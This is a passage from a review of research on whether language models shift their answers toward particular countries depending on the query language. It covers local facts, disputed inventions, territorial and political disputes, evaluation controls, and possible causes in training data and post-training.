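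Only erasure clearly contradicts the idea that answers follow the query language. Selection is ambiguous, because a model that answers "911" in Spanish may be giving Mexico's emergency number. In intrusion, the most common type, the model still gives the local answer. The judge found no listed answer in about 18% of responses, and another 6.5% gave only the American one. Roughly three quarters therefore contained an answer valid in at least one country where people speak the language.

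The newer models usually followed the query language too, but they often added the United States to their answers. Kim and Kim's test was unlikely to detect this, because its instructions discouraged lists and its tables don't identify answers that named a third country.

The tests provide weaker evidence that the models favoured the United States over other foreign countries. The judge could select only local answers and the American one, so a Japanese answer to a Korean question, for example, could not affect the score. To test for this preference, an evaluator would have to count wrongly given British, Chinese and Japanese answers in the same way as American ones.

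Among countries that share a language, responses usually favored the larger ones. Spanish responses over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. French responses over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. English responses over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

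Mor-Lan and colleagues compared these results with the number of speakers in each country. A country's ratio of observed to expected matches rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. The logarithm of the number of speakers accounted for 41% of the variation between countries, leaving most of it unexplained. Spain has far fewer speakers than Mexico, for example, yet both were over-represented.

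In every family of open models tested, models scored higher for American bias after instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) than before it, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. However, tuning tended to reduce the imbalance between countries that share a language.

Tuned models listed more answers per question, which could explain both results. The increase in listed answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in American bias, but only 0.47 with the reduced imbalance between countries, and the latter could be due to chance (*p* = 0.146). Any mention of the American answer raises the score, so a model that starts listing five countries will look more American even if it has no special preference for the United States. The comparison shows that tuning leads to more American answers, but not that it makes models assume more often that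 the user is American.

### Disputed inventions

Guey and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies did. In June 2026 they collected 75,896 usable responses from eleven models: five from American developers, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3; five from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus; and one from the French company Mistral.

Alexander Popov had the largest gain, rising from 48% to 85% of responses about the radio in Russian. Several other inventors also gained in their assigned languages. Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian claimant to the aeroplane, rose from 66% to 81% in Portuguese. Philipp Reis, the German claimant to the telephone, rose from 51% to 65% in German. Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant to printing, rose from 59% to 71% in Korean.

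Like Newton, the Wright brothers, Alexander Graham Bell and Guglielmo Marconi had almost no room to gain, since they appeared in 98% to 100% of responses whatever the language. Marconi's assigned language is Italian, so this stability isn't limited to English-language inventors.

Asking about the radio in Russian mostly added Popov's name to the responses, and nearly all of them still named Marconi. LocQA has a similar pattern in reverse, with a local answer that changes with the query language and an American one that appears beside it. In both cases, a test that allowed only one answer would have forced the model to drop one of the two.

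Across all disputes, 60.5% of responses presented the credit as openly disputed, and 34.9% named a main inventor but acknowledged a rival or a dispute. Only 4.6% presented one inventor as settled fact. This happened most often for insulin (23.6%) and the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%), and never for calculus. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-Plus did it in 11% to 12% of their responses, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite in 1% to 2%. Some of this gap is due to response length, because models that write less name fewer people.

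Response length doesn't explain the language effect. Responses in an inventor's assigned language were slightly shorter on average than responses in other languages, and the overall odds ratio of 1.80 for asking in that language is adjusted for length.

The models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the study can't separate the effect of reading Russian from the effect of writing it. Guey and colleagues propose keeping the reply in one language while changing the language of the question. The study also can't show whether Chinese models favour Chinese inventors, because it includes only one main claimant from China.

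### Questions about named people and places

When a question names its subject, the model doesn't have to guess which country the user means, so any national shift in its answers between languages is an error. The evidence for this kind of shift is weaker than for shifts on questions that leave the country unstated.

In a study published in December 2025, Munis and colleagues tested four small models and reported bias scores above 0.5 in 31% of topics. That percentage fits five of the dataset's 16 topics, but they list only 13 for the bias test, and five of 13 would be 38%. The models' average scores were close, from 0.278 for Gemma-3-4B to 0.364 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma was also the least accurate model at ranking the correct answers, so its lower bias score is not clearly a strength.

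Turkish prompts had higher bias scores than Italian ones in 83% of topics, but the averages were close, at 0.333 and 0.312. The evaluators' choice of which Turkish and Italian names to look for could easily account for a gap of 0.02. Without an English baseline, the averages also don't show how much the language of the prompt contributed to them.

A test of biographical facts found large differences between languages but no consistent advantage to asking about people in their own language. In *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) put questions in nine languages to twelve open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The questions covered 2,079 dead writers, politicians, actors and other creators, 231 for each language. The researchers matched the nine groups by the number of Wikipedia editions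 that covered each person, so that no group was more famous than the others.

The questions covered each person's date of birth, place of birth, citizenship and occupation. The query language accounted for about 63% of the variation in scores for place of birth and 91% for occupation. For citizenship, the query language and the person's language mattered about equally. The questions about dates of birth were too difficult to show much, since about 90% of the correctly formatted answers were wrong.

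Italian was the best query language for places of birth in all nine groups of speakers. A bias towards Italy would have improved accuracy for Italian speakers and reduced it for everyone else, so this looks like a general difference in accuracy between query languages. Arabic was the worst query language for all the models, and they often answered questions about Arabic speakers much more accurately in English or German.

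Iferroudjene and colleagues conclude that asking about a person in that person's own language doesn't reliably help. That is sound advice for choosing a query language, but it doesn't rule out a national shift. Suppose a model scores 70% on English questions about either group, but in Arabic it scores 50% on questions about Arabic speakers and 40% on questions about everyone else. English gives better results for both groups, yet the model's Arabic answers are ten points more accurate for Arabic speakers than for others. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare groups within the same query language and then read the wrong answers.

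In November 2025, Tanwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight mostly older models, which often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in the country's main language. On questions about monuments in nine countries, GPT-4 answered 96% correctly in English and 81% in Chinese. These differences are large enough to distort a test of national bias, because a model that can't recall a Chinese fact in Chinese will appear not to follow the query language.

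### Political disputes

A model's home country seems to matter more in some political disputes than in questions of fact, but the evidence is uneven, and Kim and Kim's results show the effect clearly only for Bllossom. On the three disputes involving Korea, Bllossom took Korea's side in 31 of 48 responses and the other side in 6. The query language made little difference, as Bllossom favoured Korea in 7 of 12 responses to Korean queries, 8 to Chinese, 7 to Japanese and 9 to English. But Llama 3, an American model, also favoured Korea in these disputes, by 24 responses to 14, so Bllossom's home country can't explain all of its lean toward Korea. Qwen1.5 favoured China by only 14 to 11 in the two disputes involving China. Rakuten took Japan's side 8 times and the opposing side 18 times.

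The developer's country made a much larger difference in a test about Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten prompts to 17 models in February 2026, in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. One prompt was "Is Taiwan a country?" A response passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided phrases that Ko associates with Beijing. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the score measures agreement with Taiwan's position rather than accuracy or neutrality.

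| Developers | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| American (10 models) | 81 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Chinese (6 models) | 15 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| French (1 model) | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 100 of 170 | 101 of 170 |

For several of the prompts counted as failures, Qwen3 Max returned only an error message rather than a political statement. Ko attributes these errors to filtering by the provider. Even so, the gap between American and Chinese models is far larger than any gap between the two languages.

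Ko writes that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but the results show only 12 with verdicts that differed by language. Of the other three, Llama 3.3 passed the same nine prompts in both languages, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten in both. Ko appears to have counted every model without a perfect score as inconsistent.

Of the twelve inconsistent models, seven passed more prompts in English and five passed more in Chinese, which is why the totals are almost equal. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o each passed eight in Chinese and ten in English, while DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. If models simply followed the country that uses the script, they would have agreed with Taiwan more often in Traditional Chinese than in English.

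Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have deliberately trained their models to promote Beijing's position to English speakers. The evidence is weak. Apart from DeepSeek Chat, only Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 did worse in English, each by a single prompt, and MiniMax M2 did better. Ko reports that DeepSeek Chat's difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), but the test used is unreliable for such small counts. An exact sign test on the four changes, all in the same direction, gives *p* = 0.125.

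The strongest evidence against a language effect comes from Salnikov and colleagues. They collected 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War, each involving two of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. Each prompt contained a neutral description of the event and a statement of each side's view. The model had to choose one view, call both equally correct or call both wrong.

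The researchers ran the test in English, Russian, French and Chinese on GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B and the Russian model GigaChat-Max. They report only marginal differences between languages. Some individual differences look larger, but they amount to only a few events. In the 14 events between the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American view 79% of the time in English and 57% in Chinese, a difference of three events. Qwen2.5 rose from 29% to 50%, also a difference of three events, so the two changes cancel out.

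Combining all the events that involve China gives a steadier figure. In the basic version of the test, the four models chose China's view in 80 of 248 responses in English (32%) and 87 of 248 in Chinese (35%). An effect as large as the one Kim and Kim found for facts would be obvious in these totals. A small effect is still possible, and some answers may have changed in opposite directions and offset each other.

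A model's home country had no consistent effect on its choices in this test either. In English, GigaChat-Max chose the American view in 64% of the events involving both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet view in 28%. Qwen2.5 chose the American view slightly more often than the Chinese one. These results are compatible with the large gap in Ko's test, because Chinese regulators treat Taiwan's status as far more sensitive than most of the events in this dataset.

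### Why the results differ

Several of the studies can be compared by how much more often a model gives a country's answer, or chooses that country from a territory's claimants, in that country's language than in other languages. The table includes Li and colleagues' study of disputed territories, whose result falls between the extremes.

| Study | What the prompt contains | Increase in the country's own language |
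|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | A question about "your country" | From about 30 to nearly 60 points, depending on the model |
| Guey and colleagues | A question about an invention, with or without two claimants' names | 0 to 37 points for the inventors listed |
| Li and colleagues | A territory and the names of its claimants | 14 points for GPT-4 |
| Salnikov and colleagues | An event and a statement of each side's view | 3 points for China, compared with English |

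The effect tends to shrink as the prompt supplies more of the answer. In Kim and Kim's factual questions, the query language is the only clue to which country "your country" refers to. In the test of historical conflicts, the prompt contains both national views, so the model can compare them without recalling Chinese or American accounts of the event.

When Salnikov and colleagues told the models in that test, in English, to answer as a Chinese patriot, the models chose China's view in at least 93% of the events between China and the United States. Writing the prompt in Chinese without that instruction had a much smaller effect. The language of a prompt may suggest which country's facts a user needs without suggesting that the user wants that country's opinions.

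Guey and colleagues tested the same models with questions that supplied names and questions that didn't, and found a stronger language effect when the question named nobody. This is the best evidence that the form of the question matters. Supplying names doesn't always remove the effect, since Li and colleagues named the claimants in every question and still found a clear difference for GPT-4. Their prompts gave no arguments for either side and no option to call the claims equal, which may have let the language influence the choice more.

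The difference between Kim and Kim's results and LocQA's has more to do with how many answers a model could give. Kim and Kim asked for one direct answer, and the models usually gave the query country's. LocQA set no such limit, and the models often gave both the local answer and the American one. Wang and Suresh show that asking for only the best answer can strongly change the same models' responses.

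The effect is not consistently smaller in newer models. Guey and colleagues found it in models from 2026, while Salnikov and colleagues found almost none in models available a year earlier. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences either, because Kim and Kim's small models showed a large effect on factual questions, while Bllossom showed almost none on disputes. Changing the kind of question changed the result even when the model and the four languages stayed the same.

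## Deciding whether an answer that follows the language is a fault

If a user asks in Japanese for the international dialling code and a model answers "+81", that answer raises the model's inference bias rate. But the rate doesn't show why the model gave the answer. A high rate has three main explanations, some more worrying than others.

The model may be inferring the user's country from the language. Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, so Japan's code is probably the one they need. The inference is much weaker for Spanish, because even Mexico, the largest Spanish-speaking country, has only about a quarter of the native speakers.

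The model may also lack the other countries' facts in the query language. For example, a Korean model may have learned South Korea's code from Korean text and be unable to recall it in Japanese. It would then answer a Japanese question with Japan's code because that is the only one it can recall in Japanese.

The model may instead be repeating one country's position in a dispute. If it says in Japanese that the islets of Dokdo, or Takeshima, belong to Japan, but says in Korean that they belong to South Korea, a guess about the user's location can't justify the difference, because ownership of the islets doesn't depend on where the user is.

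Each explanation has its own control:

| Explanation | Control question, asked in Japanese | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about the user's location | "I live in South Korea. What is the international dialling code?" | The answer changes to +82 |
| Missing fact | "What is South Korea's international dialling code?" | The model fails, although it can answer in Korean |
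| National account | "Which country administers the islets?" and "Which countries claim them?" | These answers are the same in Korean, but the answer about ownership is not |

Testing for missing facts first makes sense, since a model that hasn't learned South Korea's code can't switch to it. All three explanations may also apply to one model, on different questions.

### What naming the country reveals

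Mor-Lan and colleagues ran a named-country control on all 32 of their models, with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They then measured the share of each model's errors in which it gave the American answer. That share tended to be larger for more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly.

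A model can give the American answer in a larger share of its errors than another model does, yet give it less often overall. A model that gets 70% of the questions right and gives the American answer in 20% of its errors gives it on 6% of all questions. One that gets 90% right and gives it in 40% of its errors gives it on only 4%.

Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American lean is more than a random fallback for missing knowledge, but a non-random fallback is hard to rule out.

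A strong model that doesn't know the retirement age in Mali may guess the American one because it is the most familiar, while a weak model answers with nonsense. Asking about Mali in a second language would help to show whether a model lacks the fact or fails to use it. If it gives the right age in English but the American one in French, it has learned the fact. The study's judge also recorded an American answer when a response mentioned the American figure only for comparison, so some of these errors may be wrong local figures followed by a remark about the United States.

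Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much it helps to state the user's country. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is the usual colour there. They call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap and define it as

gap = share correct in English with the country stated − share correct in the local language without it

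where a typical statement is "I live in Turkey". The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for the small model Aya-8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. It was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion one.

The formula changes both the language and whether the prompt states the country. Suppose a model scores 90% in English with the country stated, 60% in Bengali with it stated and 40% in Bengali without it. The gap is 50 points, but 30 of them come from the model's weaker Bengali and only 20 from the missing statement. Veselovsky and colleagues tested all four combinations of language and statement, so an evaluator can use the proper control and compare Bengali prompts with and without the country stated.

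They also found that starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly narrowed the gap. This suggests that the models had much of the local knowledge and needed only a hint to use it. But in the two-option questions about names and cities, a model given a Turkish word could answer correctly just by picking whichever option looked Turkish. An open question, such as how many seats Turkey's parliament has, is a stricter test of knowledge.

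### Separating the language of the question from the language of the answer

Guey and colleagues proposed a control that varies the query language while keeping the answer language fixed, but they had not run it when they published. The control would show whether models name Alexander Popov in Russian because the question is in Russian or because the answer is. The invented percentages below show how often a model would name him under each explanation.

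| Question | Answer | If reading Russian matters | If writing Russian matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Russian | 85% | 85% |
| Russian | English | 85% | 50% |
| English | Russian | 50% | 85% |
| English | English | 50% | 50% |

Every prompt needs an instruction about the answer language, even when the question and answer languages match. Otherwise, the presence of the instruction becomes another difference between the rows. "Answer in Russian" also suggests that the reader is Russian. Asking for every answer in Danish would avoid that problem, because Denmark has no claimant to the invention of the radio.

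Bladon and Bent (2026) used a similar design in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, but with political judgements instead of facts. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The model only had to choose A or B, so it didn't write in either language. For two models, they translated the description and the question separately. The scores are log-odds, where zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and a negative score means the odds are in the other country's favour.

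| Description | Question | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | −3.02 | +3.09 |
| English | Chinese | −1.09 | +2.40 |
| Chinese | English | −0.03 | +2.52 |
| Chinese | Chinese | −0.07 | +1.86 |

The language changed the scores even though the models didn't have to write anything in that language. For Qwen, using Chinese reduced its preference for China, the opposite of a national shift. Bladon and Bent attribute Mistral's change almost entirely to the language of the description, but translating only the question produced about two thirds of it. Mistral's figures are also shaky, because in English the model gave A and B a combined probability of only 9%.

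### Three positions on localisation

Mor-Lan and colleagues consider a model biased when it fails to localise its answers. Local knowledge is of no use to the person asking if the model doesn't apply it. They also want developers to treat location separately from language, since a language rarely points to one country.

Li and colleagues accept that users may want responses that fit their cultural norms, but object when territorial facts change with the language. They reason that people can agree that wedding customs differ between cultures, whereas one country's claim to a territory excludes another's. They worry that this behaviour will deepen divisions between countries, and compare it to sycophancy, in which a model repeats the opinions a user seems to hold.

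Guey and colleagues see no harm in local relevance itself, and think a Russian user may benefit from hearing about Popov. They object that users aren't told the answer depends on the language, and that people who ask in English are the least likely to hear about the rivals to famous English-speaking inventors.

None of the three papers discusses all of the cases below, so some of the entries extend their arguments.

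| Answer that follows the language | Mor-Lan and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Guey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local emergency number | Desirable, if it doesn't favour the largest countries | Acceptable, since no country disputes another's number | Acceptable, if the response says which country it is for |
| Popov as inventor of the radio, in Russian | Outside their test, which covers facts that differ by place | A fault, if the credit itself changes | Acceptable, if the user learns that the answer depends on the language |
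| Japan as owner of Dokdo/Takeshima, in Japanese | Outside their test | A fault | A fault, unless the user learns the same |

The emergency number is the easiest case in principle, but two of the positions conflict on it. For a question in Spanish, the safest response gives labeled numbers for several countries or asks where the user is. But a response that includes 911 raises LocQA's score for American bias, even when it labels the number correctly. Following the advice of Guey and colleagues could therefore make a model score worse on LocQA.

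A user who asks about the radio in Russian is fairly well informed. Nearly all the Russian responses also named Marconi, and across all languages fewer than 1% of the responses about the radio presented one inventor as settled fact. Users of other languages miss more, because about half of the responses in those languages left Popov out. Guey and colleagues didn't measure how often a response warned that its content depended on the language. A model probably couldn't give that warning reliably, because it has no access to what it would have written in another language. The warning would be unnecessary if responses in every language named the main claimants.

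A response in either Korean or Japanese could state that South Korea administers the islets and that Japan also claims them, which would satisfy all three positions. This is harder when the question forces a choice of owner, as it did when Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 about Crimea. GPT-4's explanations in Russian and Ukrainian overlapped far more than its choices. It chose Russia in Russian but noted that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and it chose Ukraine in Ukrainian, noting that the annexation was illegal.

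*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in web data, describes a similar difference in news coverage. Russian media emphasise who controls territory in the war, while Ukrainian media emphasise who it belongs to under international law. A model trained on both could learn this difference.

Li and colleagues also found that instructions could weaken or strengthen the effect. GPT-4's relative difference between the controller's language and the others was 22%. It fell to 10% when they told the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and rose to 34% when they told it instead to answer as a citizen of the country whose language they were using. But for territories without a single known controller, the peacekeeper instruction reduced agreement between languages from 66% to 56%, so asking a model to be neutral does not remove the need for a precise question.

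### Whether a model has a home country

The model bias rate assumes that each model has a home country, but Kim and Kim concede that their mapping is "imprecise". Bllossom 8B, for example, has South Korean developers and intended users, but its developers made it by training an American model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, further on Korean. If an evaluator assigned it to the United States, its home country would be the same as the query country for English, so its 47% of American answers in English would no longer count as evidence of inference bias alone. Rakuten 7B has a similar history, since its Japanese developers started from Mistral 7B, a French model.

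This shared origin makes Bllossom and Llama 3 useful to compare. When asked in Korean, Bllossom gave South Korea's answer to 61 of the 70 questions and Llama 3 to 30. Llama 3 gave the American answer to 11, but six of those answers also matched South Korea's, so only five were exclusively American. Bllossom therefore matched South Korea on at least 31 questions where Llama 3 didn't, and on at least 26 of those, Llama 3 matched neither country. The Korean training seems mostly to have added South Korean answers where Llama 3 gave neither country's, rather than to have replaced American ones. That looks more like added knowledge, or a greater tendency to answer, than a national outlook.

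The developer's nationality is also a poor guide to a model's default. Almost all the models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested leaned towards American answers, and several of them came from Chinese developers. It is safer to list a model's developer, base model and main training languages separately, and to count its matches with every country in every language. The evaluator can then measure whether the model leans towards one country across query languages instead of assuming it.

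### What causes the shift

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that governments already influence models through the text in their training data. They built the case in steps, mainly about China:

1. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 1.6% of the documents overlapped heavily with articles that the state had scripted or curated, 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.
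2. They trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect.
3. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Human raters found the Chinese response more favourable to China in 75% of the pairs, but in only about half when the question wasn't about China.
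4. They compared 37 countries that each have most of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment with Llama 2 resembles commercial training. Still, the steps together are good evidence that training text contributes to national accounts of politics.

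The findings of Waight and colleagues are less directly relevant to factual questions, because the researchers measured how favourable a response was, not whether it was correct. That measure doesn't apply to a fact such as a dialling code. Documents about football and the weather also overlapped with state articles no more than average. A smaller study of vaccination schedules, which differ between countries much as emergency numbers do, is more relevant. It suggests that public health institutions can also influence models, and that the influence depends on how exclusively a language is tied to one country. The same process could teach a model both a useful local fact and a one-sided political account, so knowing the cause of an answer doesn't settle whether it is a fault.

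Guey and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation for inventors. If models name Popov when asked in Russian because their training text contains more about him in that language, the length of his Russian Wikipedia article should account for much of the effect. But adding article length to the analysis lowered the odds ratio for asking in the inventor's language only from 1.59 to 1.50. Wikipedia is a small and heavily translated part of the training text, however, so news, schoolbooks and forums could still matter.

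Bladon and Bent attribute geopolitical preferences to post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows requests. They compared seven open models before and after this stage. When tested in English, Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15, close to neutral, to +2.91 in favour of China. Six of the seven models changed in the direction they expected from the developer's country. The American and French models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the models may have had preferences before post-training that a choice between A and B didn't reveal.

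Their results are also consistent with an effect of the training text. Before post-training, all seven models scored higher for China in Chinese than in English, by 0.32 on average. Seven shifts in the same direction would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The translations may explain this, since Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the incidents in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. But the pattern also fits the findings of Waight and colleagues. Training text may link each language to a national point of view, and post-training may then move the model's preferences in every language.

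Neither paper shows which training stage makes a model give Japan's dialling code when asked in Japanese. The incidents in Bladon and Bent's test had no correct answer to recall. The closest evidence comes from Mor-Lan and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models list more answers, including more American ones. A direct test would ask a model the same factual questions before and after post-training, with and without naming the country. If both versions give the Indonesian answer when the question names Indonesia, but only the post-trained version gives the American answer when no country is named, post-training has changed the model's default country without removing its ability to give the Indonesian answer.

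In products that search the web, the language of a question can also affect the answer after training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined the news outlets that AI systems cite and found that 16.7% of the citations to a country's outlets went to state-controlled media when users asked in that country's own language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. This matters mainly for disputed subjects, because a state broadcaster may still report undisputed facts, such as the emergency number, correctly. An evaluator can repeat the questions with search switched off to find out whether the search or the model is responsible for a difference in the answers.
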